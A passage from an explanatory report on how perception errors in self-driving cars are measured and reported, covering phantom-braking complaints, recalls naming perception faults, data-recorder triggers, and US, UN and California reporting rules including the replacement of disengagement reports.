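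The odds of a collision also depended on how often errors occurred. They did not differ significantly from the baseline at 1% and 5%, but were 2.36 times as high at 10% and 8.53 times as high at 50%. The odds were 3.86 times the baseline for errors that lasted a whole run and 2.34 times for flickering errors, which fits the idea that a planner can recover from a brief error.

The distance results are harder to believe than the collision results. The average closest distance was 8.62 metres without injection, and it shrank by 1.62 metres at an error probability of 1%, almost as much as the 1.77 metres at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues interpret the shorter distances as a loss of safety margin. But half of the 1% conditions used a single random draw at the start of the run to decide whether to inject errors, so about 99 in 100 of those runs contained no injected error. Because the reduction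 hardly depends on how often errors occur, it suggests that something else differed between runs with the injection software on and off. The collision figures do not have this problem, because they return to the baseline when errors become rare.

These numbers estimate how likely a perception error is to cause a crash once it occurs, for one junction and one deliberately simple planner. The risk from an error type is that probability multiplied by the probability that the error occurs, which the experiment doesn't measure for a real car. The simulated car had no working detector. Its perception came from the simulator's own record of where everything was, with some ordinary sensor error added in all runs, and the researchers chose the error probabilities. The experiment also inserts errors after the perception stage, where a tracker would no longer filter out the brief ones.

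The comparison probably understates the danger of ghosts. All five other vehicles were on the cross street and none was following the car, so the simulation could not produce the rear-end crash that Jin and colleagues describe.

### Phantom braking on real roads

The largest collection of field reports concerns Tesla. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into sudden braking by Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. In a letter to Tesla that May, it cited 758 complaints, a figure that is still quoted. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), gives a final count of 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, and lists no crashes or injuries.

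In the typical complaint, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while cruise control or a more advanced assistance system was on. Those figures imply an average deceleration between 1.5 m/s², which is mild, and 8.9 m/s², which is close to the limit of tyre grip. Drivers reported no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA concluded that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the braking did not close the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision. It closed the case but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

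Braking at shadows and in empty lanes suggests ghost objects, but the summary does not identify what the software had detected. Some behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing a sensor can increase both ghosts and missed objects, because the detector has less information to tell a shadow from a truck.

Neither the number of these complaints nor the figure they would be divided by is good enough to calculate a reliable rate. Tesla received almost 22 times as many complaints as NHTSA did, so the public database held only a small part of what customers reported, and it also missed drivers who complained to nobody. Publicity also changed how many people complained. According to *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*, a report from June 2022, NHTSA received at least 107 complaints in the three months to January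 2022, after 34 in the previous 22 months. The agency observed that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of its own investigation and press coverage.

Complaints to NHTSA later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 meant to reduce the braking, and they may well have worked. Owners may also have grown used to the braking, stopped using the system or seen no point in complaining again. The complaint counts alone aren't enough to determine which of these explains the decline.

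The summary gives 695,000 cars as the denominator but no mileage. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents. If each car had covered 5,000 miles with the system on, that would be one complaint per 134,000 miles. At 20,000 miles per car, it would be one per 537,000. If only one event in a hundred led to a complaint, the first figure would become one event per 1,340 miles. The same count is therefore consistent with very different event rates.

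NHTSA had data closer to a crash rate when it examined Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that lets owners move their car across a car park with a phone app. Particle.news' *NHTSA Closes Tesla Smart Summon Probe After Low-Speed Incidents, Citing Software Fixes* gives 97 crashes in millions of sessions. If "millions" means as few as two million, that is about one reported crash per 20,000 sessions. Sessions are a sensible unit of exposure because people use the feature for a minute at a time. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 after finding minor property damage and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Some of Tesla's fixes dealt directly with perception, including better detection of cameras blocked by snow or condensation and an additional object-detection network.

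### Hit from behind

If self-driving cars brake for objects that aren't there, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. The newer figures from Cummings's study don't establish the common claim that this happens about twice as often as with human-driven cars, because they give rear-end collisions as a share of all crashes (nearly half) rather than as a rate per mile.

A company whose cars are good at avoiding collisions of their own making will tend to have a high share of crashes in which its cars are hit from behind, even if they never brake for an object that isn't there. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in 2.5 of them, while robotaxis on the same streets have 5 crashes per million miles and are also hit from behind in 2.5. The share is 50% for the robotaxis and 25% for the human drivers, but both are hit from behind equally often.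 The robotaxis' share is higher because they have two-thirds fewer crashes of other kinds.

Testing the claim would require comparing rear-end crashes per mile for robotaxis and human drivers, on similar roads and with the same minimum crash severity. Matching severity is difficult because robotaxi companies have to report minor collisions that two human drivers would often settle between themselves. A higher rate for robotaxis would still not prove phantom braking, since many drivers hit cars that have stopped for a good reason, such as a red light. Someone would have to check whether the robotaxi had a reason to stop.

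### Recalls that name a perception error

Recall documents are better evidence of cause because the company has to describe the defect. A recall of self-driving software is usually an update that the company has already installed, and the recall counts the vehicles that ran the faulty version. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, estimated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that 100% of 270 vehicles had the defect. That percentage means that all the vehicles carried the same software, and it does not measure how often the software failed.

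Two Zoox recall reports explicitly describe perception errors. In May 2025, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) stated that a car standing still or barely moving could lose track of a person lying on the ground right beside it and drive off. Zoox considered the loss of tracking highly unlikely at higher speeds and had a separate system for detecting impacts. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the software also lost track of a person. The second Zoox recall, from July 2026, covers 105 robotaxis. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, especially near active emergency scenes.

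Other Zoox recalls involved errors at later stages than perception. The 270 vehicles above could make an inaccurate prediction when another vehicle approached slowly from the side and stopped, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025). The cars had detected a real vehicle but wrongly predicted its next move. In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. The defect description in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* mentions no perception error.

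Zoox's March 2025 recall for unexpected hard braking probably wasn't caused by the cars detecting objects that weren't there. *Recall 25E019000* (2025) gives two examples of what triggered the braking: a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind, and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Both were real, so the doubtful step was the decision to brake hard for them. Zoox (2025) did not consider this a defect. It told NHTSA that the situations were rare, that the severity was low and that neither problem had recurred after April 2024. It filed the recall after NHTSA disagreed, four months after updating its driverless cars. The dates of such recalls therefore depend partly on negotiations with the regulator.

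Waymo's recalls are harder to classify as perception or planning errors. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026. The defect affected 3,791 vehicles, which could slow down for standing water and then drive into it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* says the failure to stop came "after detection", and the slowing down supports that. This looks like a planning error, unless the software detected the water and misjudged its depth.

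The June 2026 recall of 3,871 Waymo cars for entering closed construction zones on freeways involved both planning and perception errors. *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* attributes some cases to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a planning error, and others to a failure to recognise the closed zone, which is a perception error. Anyone sorting recalls by type of error would have to count this one under both types or add a third category.

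Waymo also recalled software that let its cars drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that the sensors for detecting and avoiding vulnerable road users "remained fully functional" throughout. This rules out a broken sensor, but the software may still have failed to recognise the bus's stop signal, since working sensors do not guarantee correct perception, as the Tempe crash showed. The crash with the child in Santa Monica is easier to exclude as a perception error, because NHTSA (2026) names none.

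Two of these eight recalls are for perception errors, and a third is partly for one. The sample is too small for the proportion to mean much. It also leaves out every error the company corrected in an ordinary update without deciding, or being persuaded, that it was a safety defect.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most serious open case about missed objects involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

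The cameras could no longer capture the road properly, and the software that should have detected this either did not or alerted the driver too late to react. The missing or late alert may be the worse of the two errors for the driver, because a driver who knows that the cameras are blinded can take over. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, Full Self-Driving also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

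On 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023, Tesla began changing the software that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the change might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, November 2026) identified three further deaths in crashes for which the federal reports listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from records with so many redactions. The fact that a system was engaged does not prove that it made a perception error, and the passages that might show whether it did are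 often redacted.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the missing information. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it requests the maximum distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and to alert the driver, and for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

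In another item, NHTSA asks for the miles driven each month since July 2024, split by car model and by whether Full Self-Driving, another assistance system or the human was driving. These figures would let it calculate crashes per mile. But NHTSA does not ask how many of those miles were driven in glare or fog, so a system that fails mainly in those conditions would still look safe over a year of mostly clear weather.

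## What the vehicle records and which events are reported

A self-driving car produces far more data than a company can keep, so its software has to choose which moments to save, usually within seconds. Data on a perception error at any other moment is lost, however serious the error was. Regulators hear about only a small part of the recorded errors, because most reporting rules require a report only after a crash.

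### From buffer to label

If a robotaxi's sensors produce one gigabyte of data a second, ten hours of driving would produce 36 terabytes. A fleet of 3,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would produce about 108 petabytes a day, far too much to send over a mobile network. The car therefore keeps the newest data in a rolling buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which each new second replaces the oldest. With a 30-second buffer, data older than 30 seconds is lost unless the software has saved it.

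When the software detects a trigger, such as a collision or hard braking, it copies a window of data from the buffer to permanent storage, often including a few seconds from after the event. Later the car uploads part of that window, perhaps the list of objects and compressed video from one camera. A saved perception error isn't identified as an error until a person or a program labels what was really in the scene.

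The object list takes up very little space. Twenty objects updated ten times a second, at 100 bytes each, come to 20 kilobytes a second, or 72 megabytes an hour. That is 1/50,000 of the raw data in this example, so a company could afford to keep every object its cars ever reported. But nobody could find the errors by reading the list alone, because a ghost object looks like any other entry and a missed object has no entry. Checking the list requires sensor data from the same moment, which takes up far more space.

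### What each trigger misses

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Impacts strong enough for the car to register | Near misses and very light contact |
| Hard braking | Deceleration above a limit, such as 4 m/s² | Ghosts that cause gentle braking, and missed objects for which the car never brakes |
| Takeover | Moments when a human takes control | Errors that nobody noticed, and every error in an empty car |
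| Fault code | Broken, blocked or disconnected parts | Wrong output from parts that work |
| Sensor disagreement | An object in the lidar data that the cameras do not show, or the reverse | Errors that all the sensors share |

Companies can tune these triggers, but a more sensitive trigger also records more ordinary driving. If a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a nonexistent object 60 metres ahead, it needs to brake at only 1.6 m/s² to stop in time, so a trigger set at 4 m/s² would miss the event. A trigger set at 1.5 m/s² would catch it, but would also record many routine stops at red lights. A fault code would not have helped in the Tempe crash, because Uber's software reported no failure.

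Sensor disagreement is the most promising trigger on the list because it does not depend on what the car or a human did. It could have flagged the Cruise robotaxi's error when it rejected correct lidar data about the back of a bus. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but glare or fog is likely to affect several of them at once.

An error made with high confidence can avoid all five. For example, a car might pass a child standing still at the kerb while its software classifies the child as a post for four seconds, with 97% confidence. The cameras, lidar and radar all detect something narrow and upright. The planner predicts that a post will stay where it is, so the car keeps the same speed and path. The child does stay still, and the safety driver sees nothing odd about driving past a child. At 50 km/h, the car travels 56 metres during the error, and the buffer overwrites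 the evidence half a minute later. Saving every object with a low confidence score would not help, since this score was high.

Triggers also distort any rate calculated from the saved clips. If reviewers find a ghost in 30 of 100 hard-braking clips, they can estimate how often hard braking involves a ghost, but not how often the car detects ghosts, because they have no clips of ghosts that didn't make the car brake hard.

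### Recorders that the law requires

Companies choose most triggers themselves and can change them with a software update. For crashes and a few other events, regulators set a minimum.

| Recorder | What it stores | Does it store perceived objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash event data recorder (US) | Speed, pedals, seat belts and airbags | No |
| UN data storage system, Regulation No. 157 | Times of mode changes, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and faults | No |
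| UN data storage system, Regulation No. 185 | Images and other safety data | Unclear |
| China's standard GB 44497-2024 | System state, motion, driver's actions and surroundings | Surroundings, though perhaps not the planner's list |
| California's recorder | Sensor data from before a collision | Not by itself, though the state can ask for them |

The crash event data recorder is usually part of the airbag system. US rules do not require carmakers to fit one, but they specify what it must store if fitted. The main items are the car's speed and pedal use over the last 5 seconds before the impact, and the change in speed during it. A 2024 amendment extends the 5 seconds to 20 for future cars. None of these data describe the car's surroundings.

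Such a recorder may not register a collision with a pedestrian. It starts saving data when an airbag deploys or when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If a car weighing 1,800 kilograms hits a person weighing 75 kilograms at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h.

The UN data storage system was originally meant to establish whether the human or the software was driving. Under Regulation No. 157, the UN's 2021 rules for automated lane keeping, it stores a time-stamped entry when the software switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. If the car made an emergency stop for an object that wasn't there, an investigator could learn when the manoeuvre began and ended, but not what the software had braked for.

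The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a much broader regulation for driverless systems, Regulation No. 185, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It covers buses and trucks as well as cars, and it requires a data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a late correction to the draft, from April, that makes images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs lists the same change for a parallel set of UN rules for countries such as the United States that do not apply UN regulations directly.

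Images are an excellent reference for what was actually in the scene. Radar detected the woman in Tempe 5.6 seconds before impact, so a 7-second window would have covered the entire episode, and any viewer could have identified a person pushing a bicycle. But the images would not have shown that the software was classifying her as a vehicle. Finding a perception error requires a record of both the actual scene and the software's interpretation of it.

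In February 2026, while Regulation No. 185 was being drafted, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom submitted a proposal on "detected objects" and the precision of the stored data. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists the proposal but does not say whether they wanted to add, change or remove such a field. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mentions further changes to the data-recording specifications before the final version in June, without listing them. It is therefore uncertain whether No. 185 requires a car to store the objects it perceived, which is the detail of the regulation that matters most for counting perception errors.

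China's mandatory standard, in force since January 2026, goes further than UN Regulation No. 157 because it also covers the car's surroundings. The usefulness of this record depends on the form of the data, because it can consist of images, which would leave the same gap as the UN regulation.

California requires the longest sensor record. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision in autonomous mode. The data must be read-only and stay in the mechanism until someone extracts them, and the company must keep them for three years. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the same minimum for cars in commercial service. The certification it requires from companies explicitly refers to the sensor data. Its definition of the recorder is looser, referring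 to technical information about the sensors' "status and operation", which, read alone, might allow a log showing only that the lidar was on and working.

If the company has kept the version of the driving software that the car was using, an engineer can run it again on 30 seconds of sensor data and see which objects it reports. This works fairly well but not perfectly, because the tracker starts with an empty memory, whereas on the road it had been following some of those objects since before the recording began.

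After a collision, the testing rules let the state request the distance and relative speed of the relevant "targets", the commands that the software issued, and camera footage with target tracking drawn on it. This footage is a clear record of perception errors because a hallucinated object appears as an empty box and a missed pedestrian has no box around them. However, a company has to hand it over only if the state asks. The rules apply only from Level 3 upwards, so they do not cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

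### The US crash-reporting order

The main US source of crash reports is a standing order from NHTSA to more than a hundred carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi companies. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes in which a system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a last-moment takeover does not remove a crash from the data. An attempt to switch the system on during those 30 seconds also counts, even if the system did not engage.

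| What happened | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
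| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

Each row assumes that none of the rows above it applies.

The last row matters for phantom braking because the crash it is most likely to cause is a driver hitting the robotaxi from behind. Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated car, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Now they can leave out minor crashes in which the car is hit from behind. Anyone comparing rear-end crashes across that date has to remove the minor ones from the earlier years, or the count will drop even if phantom braking is just as common.

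The gap is wider for driver-assistance cars. If a Tesla brakes for a shadow and another car hits it from behind, knocking off its bumper, the crash produces no report if nobody goes to hospital and no airbag deploys. In 2025, NHTSA also dropped the requirement to report tow-away crashes involving these cars.

The order defines a crash broadly, including cases where the automated car touched nothing but contributed by braking or steering. If a car brakes for an object that isn't there and the driver behind swerves into a barrier, the company has to report it, provided the harm meets one of the thresholds and the company hears about it. News stories, customer complaints and lawsuits all count as notice, even before the company has checked them. A robotaxi company that records video around its cars will probably know about such a crash, but a carmaker may not if its customer drove on without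 noticing.

NHTSA defends the changes mainly on the grounds that they save effort. The order used to require companies to report the most serious crashes within one day, so they needed staff available on weekends and holidays, even though the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA estimates that the annual paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The five-day deadline seems harmless for counting errors. Ending the monthly "nothing to report" form seems riskier, because when a company files nothing, readers can no longer tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

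The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of crashes. NHTSA warns that totals in its charts can exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may have reported the same crash with different details. Since June 2025, one report per crash has usually been enough. This change should reduce duplicates, but it is another difference between the newer and older data.

The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* describes a plan to make the reporting permanent. California's testing rules require companies to send the state the full federal crash report, and to keep reporting on the June 2025 terms if NHTSA withdraws the order.

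### Reporting under UN, EU and UK rules

Regulation No. 185 relies more on reports from vehicles in use than older vehicle rules do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the UN forum that the regulation depends more on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (a company's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough) than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must continuously monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

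That approach makes sense for perception, since no test track can include every shadow, costume and half-hidden child. But it also means the regulator depends on the data that the company's triggers save. If a car classified a child as a post and no trigger saved the event, the manufacturer could miss the error even if it monitored its fleet diligently and reported everything it found.

No. 185 is too new to have produced any data. UN regulations of this type normally enter into force about six months after adoption, so this one should do so in early 2027. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to inform authorities of serious safety events during service and to submit periodic reports. Those reports go to the authorities, so they are of little use to outside researchers.

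In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government demand information from companies and investigate incidents. Ministers plan to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Most of the detail on what companies must record and report depends on secondary legislation, so the Act alone does not settle whether they will have to include the objects a vehicle perceived.

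### One record for the error and the human response

Comparing perception errors with takeovers would be much easier if companies stored both in the same record. In the example below, a car travelling at 50 km/h detected an object that wasn't there 20 metres ahead, close enough to cause hard braking. The driver following half a second behind hit the car.

| Field | Example | In public US crash reports? |
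|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 16:42:07.3 | Yes, less precisely |
| Software version | 8.2.1 | Only if the company does not keep it confidential |
| Perceived objects | Stationary car in own lane, 20 m ahead, 91% confidence, on the list for 1.7 s | No |
| Corrected objects | Nothing there; shadow of a bridge | No |
| Vehicle action | Braked at 4.8 m/s², from 50 to 21 km/h | Only in outline |
| Human action | None; driver's seat empty | Whether the system was engaged, but not why a human took over |
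| Outcome | Hit from behind at a closing speed of about 25 km/h | Yes |
| Trigger | Collision | No |

The trigger field is there to deal with the distortion described above. Without it, a researcher cannot separate clips the car saved because of a crash from clips it saved because a human took over, and would mix groups with very different error rates.

The two object fields show whether an event was a perception error, but public reports have no place for either. A company could describe the ghost in the free-text narrative, but that is one of only three items in the federal report that NHTSA allows companies to claim as confidential. The others are the version of the automation system and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA publishes everything else on the grounds that the police and existing crash databases make such information widely available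 anyway. The confidential items are therefore close to the only ones that an outsider could not find elsewhere.

Companies have an understandable reason to resist publishing more. Competitors could learn a good deal about how a system works from a list of perceived objects with confidence scores, and a lawyer suing the company would find the list very useful. Companies with a pure end-to-end system could honestly enter only "unknown" in the field.

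Small changes can determine whether such a record reaches a regulator. If the driver behind had left a one-second gap, she would have stopped in time, and the company would not have had to report the event to NHTSA. The braking, at 4.8 m/s², would also have been just below the 5 m/s² threshold for California's new braking reports. If the company had set its own hard-braking trigger at 5 m/s² too, the buffer would have overwritten the event unless a safety driver had taken over.

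## What takeover reports count, and what replaced them in California

A takeover by a safety driver usually leaves a record, even if nobody crashes. From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report many of these takeovers, and journalists, researchers and campaigners used the reports to judge how well the cars drove. The state has now replaced them with a narrower report on takeovers and new reports on hard braking and stalled cars, but many perception errors fall outside all of these.

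### The old disengagement reports

Every company with a California testing permit had to report its miles in automated mode and its disengagements each year. Under the legal definition quoted in VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, a disengagement occurred when automated mode ended because of a detected failure of the technology, or when safe operation required the safety driver to switch that mode off and take "immediate manual control".

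The second part depends on someone's judgement. Suppose a safety driver takes over because a cyclist ahead looks unsteady, although the car has already begun to slow. One company might report this because the driver thought safety required it, while another might review the recording, conclude that the car would have responded safely, and leave it out. According to VentureBeat, critics thought the definition gave companies room to withhold information.

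California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the rule more broadly. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old reports as covering any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies that read the rule this way reported many takeovers that didn't involve an error, while companies that followed the legal definition strictly left those out. If both kinds of company filed reports, their totals weren't comparable.

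The reports also covered only part of the driving. The last set runs from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025 and includes more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). It excludes simulation, private roads, other states and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's. It also excludes cars in commercial service, an omission that matters more every year. Waymo's whole fleet now covers the same distance in a little over two weeks, though most of its cities are outside California.

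The reports were also slow to come out. The DMV published that last set on 20 February 2026, so a takeover on the first day of the period became public almost 15 months later.

The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, would have required companies to report every disengagement from July 2025, in both testing and commercial service. The requirement did not take effect, since the DMV's February 2026 press release still lists commercial service as exempt. It might have changed less than its supporters hoped, because most robotaxis in commercial service have no safety driver to take over.

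### Perception errors in the old reports

Companies had to give a cause for each disengagement, and some causes were clearly perception errors. In the reports for 2017, Baidu listed misclassified traffic lights and delays in recognising pedestrians, according to The Drive's *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars’ Shortcomings*. Delphi described a car that had difficulty identifying a particular traffic light. Waymo admitted that one of its cars had not detected a signal forbidding a right turn on red, but only in a follow-up report, after the DMV had asked eight companies to clarify their filings.

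Cruise attributed many of its disengagements to other drivers who ran stop signs, failed to yield or drifted out of their lanes. Such an explanation can be true and still omit a perception error. If another driver ran a stop sign and the Cruise car detected that vehicle a second late, the company could honestly report only the stop sign.

Some explanations were too vague to show whether the car had made a perception error. The Sacramento Bee's *California's self-driving cars are rolling* found that Mercedes-Benz had given "driver was uncomfortable" as the reason for dozens of disengagements. A driver might feel uncomfortable because the car had missed a pedestrian, or because it was passing a truck more closely than she would have.

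Banerjee, Jha and colleagues nevertheless tried to work out causes from these texts in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018). The reports covered 144 cars that had driven 1,116,605 miles in automated mode, with 5,328 disengagements, or one every 210 miles, and 42 crashes. The researchers sorted the written explanations into types of fault and attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that handle perception, decisions and control. The figure is often a useful reminder that broken hardware was not the main problem, but it is not a perception-error rate, because it includes bad decisions about objects that the car had detected correctly and depends on the companies' own wording.

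A US Department of Transportation study of the 2022 and 2023 reports found that only 4% had a distinct description. Companies used stock phrases in the rest, so outsiders sorting the reports by cause would mostly be grouping them by stock phrase. Companies may have written more varied explanations in the earlier years that Banerjee and colleagues studied, but outsiders couldn't check those against the cars' data either.

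The same study found that humans initiated 86% of the disengagements on average. This suggests that the software seldom recognised its own difficulties before a person did, as one would expect when it misses an object. But some of those takeovers were surely precautionary, so not every one reflects an error that the software failed to notice.

Researchers can identify the cause of a disengagement much more reliably from a car's logs than from a sentence or two in a takeover report. In a 2026 road test, a team drove a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, for 236 kilometres and recorded 30 disengagements. Using records of what the software had detected and planned at each moment, they attributed 12 of the disengagements (40%) to perception, or about one every 20 kilometres.

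With only 30 events, the true share for that car on those roads could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. We can also infer little from it about a commercial robotaxi, which has different sensors and software. The count covers only disengagements, so it leaves out any perception error after which the person at the wheel didn't take over.

### Why companies disliked the measure

Most self-driving companies, including Cruise and Waymo, called the disengagement reports misleading, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. In FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), which relays a Reuters story, developers argue that the reports are neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of technical progress.

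They reasonably argued that the measure makes cautious companies look worse. If a company tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt, it will report more disengagements than a company whose drivers wait, even if the two cars make identical errors. Uber's rule in Tempe, to step in only before an imminent collision, would have kept the count low because drivers would have let less urgent errors pass. Google told the DMV in December 2015 that "our objective is not to minimize disengagements", and that it wanted to gather as much data as it safely could.

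A company can also improve its figures by changing where it drives. Suppose its cars cover 10,000 miles in a city centre one year with 20 disengagements, or one every 500 miles. If the next year it drives the same city miles with the same number of disengagements, but adds 90,000 miles on quiet motorways with 5 more, the figure becomes one every 4,000 miles. The reported rate is eight times better, even though the software hasn't changed.

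A takeover can itself be a mistake. The Sacramento Bee describes a Google car that braked as it approached a junction in Mountain View because its sensors had detected another vehicle about to run a red light. The safety driver switched off automated mode, and the other vehicle ran the light and hit the Google car at 30 mph. By the newspaper's reading of the crash report, the collision might not have happened if the driver had left the software in control. Treating every takeover as evidence of a software error would add an error here, even though the car's perception was right.

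*Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, instead argues that the disengagements in the same reports show that the cars still need human drivers. This follows if the drivers were preventing crashes. According to The Sacramento Bee, companies maintained that only a small number of the takeovers might have prevented a crash, but they were judging their own cars with data that they did not publish.

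The Robot Report took a position between the two, arguing that the companies' self-reported numbers were always of questionable accuracy but were the best information available without a standard way to evaluate a self-driving car. That seems about right for the time. The disengagement reports gradually became more informative, and from the 2020 set onwards they showed where each disengagement happened and whether the safety driver or the system had initiated it. The DMV used them to follow how one company's technology changed over the years. This is more reasonable than ranking companies against each other, but it could also mislead the DMV if a company moved its tests to easier roads.

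The strongest argument for keeping the old reports is that a precautionary takeover can be the only outside sign of a perception error. If the car misses a cyclist and the safety driver brakes early, the driver prevents the crash that would have revealed the error. Excluding precautionary takeovers from the count removes a lot of noise, but it also excludes some perception errors.

### A takeover now needs a system failure

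The DMV mostly sided with the companies. It published draft rules in April 2025, held a hearing in June and revised the draft in December. Stakeholders had asked it to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, to avoid collecting many routine cases. The DMV agreed that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". In its comment letter on the revised draft, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) welcomed the switch but objected that the new rules as a whole would require more data than before, which it called highly burdensome for a developing industry.

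The rules took effect on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's rulemaking page. Under section 227.56, a company must report each time a safety driver took over in response to a driving-task system failure. Such a failure is defined as a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from "reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis".

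The duty began on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, gives the same date for the start of monthly reporting. Companies must file each month's report by the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month, even when they have nothing to report.

Each report gives the date, time and coordinates of the failure, and a description of its causes that a non-technical person can understand. The rule lists categories for the causes:

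- type of software issue or type of hardware issue
- actions of other road users
- weather, road surface or traffic conditions, and construction
- loss of communication
- other emergencies, or collisions

Perception has no category of its own, so a company could report a missed pedestrian as a software issue without saying which part of the software was at fault. The DMV can ask for more than the monthly report contains, including camera footage with the tracked objects drawn on it.

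Companies also have to report a failure regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened. This is an improvement, because a company can't leave a takeover out of its report just because a simulation showed the car missing a cyclist by half a metre.

The Final Statement of Reasons limits the duty to report driving-task system failures under section 227.56 to cases in which a safety driver took over. One sentence in the section requires companies to report "all" such failures, which, taken alone, would include those during which nobody took over. Reporting those would have been a large step towards counting unobserved errors.

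After a change of definition like this, a fall in the count doesn't show that the cars have improved. If a company had 100 disengagements a year and only 20 were responses to system failures, its total would drop by 80% even if its cars drove exactly as before. The last annual reports cover the period up to 30 November 2025, and the new reporting duty began almost nine months later. Unless the DMV collects a final report under the old rule, no report will cover the takeovers in between.

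The DMV doesn't appear to have published any of the new reports yet. When it does, parts may be missing, because companies can mark trade secrets as confidential and submit a redacted version for release under the state's public records law. Companies have to justify each redaction.

### Hard braking and stalled cars

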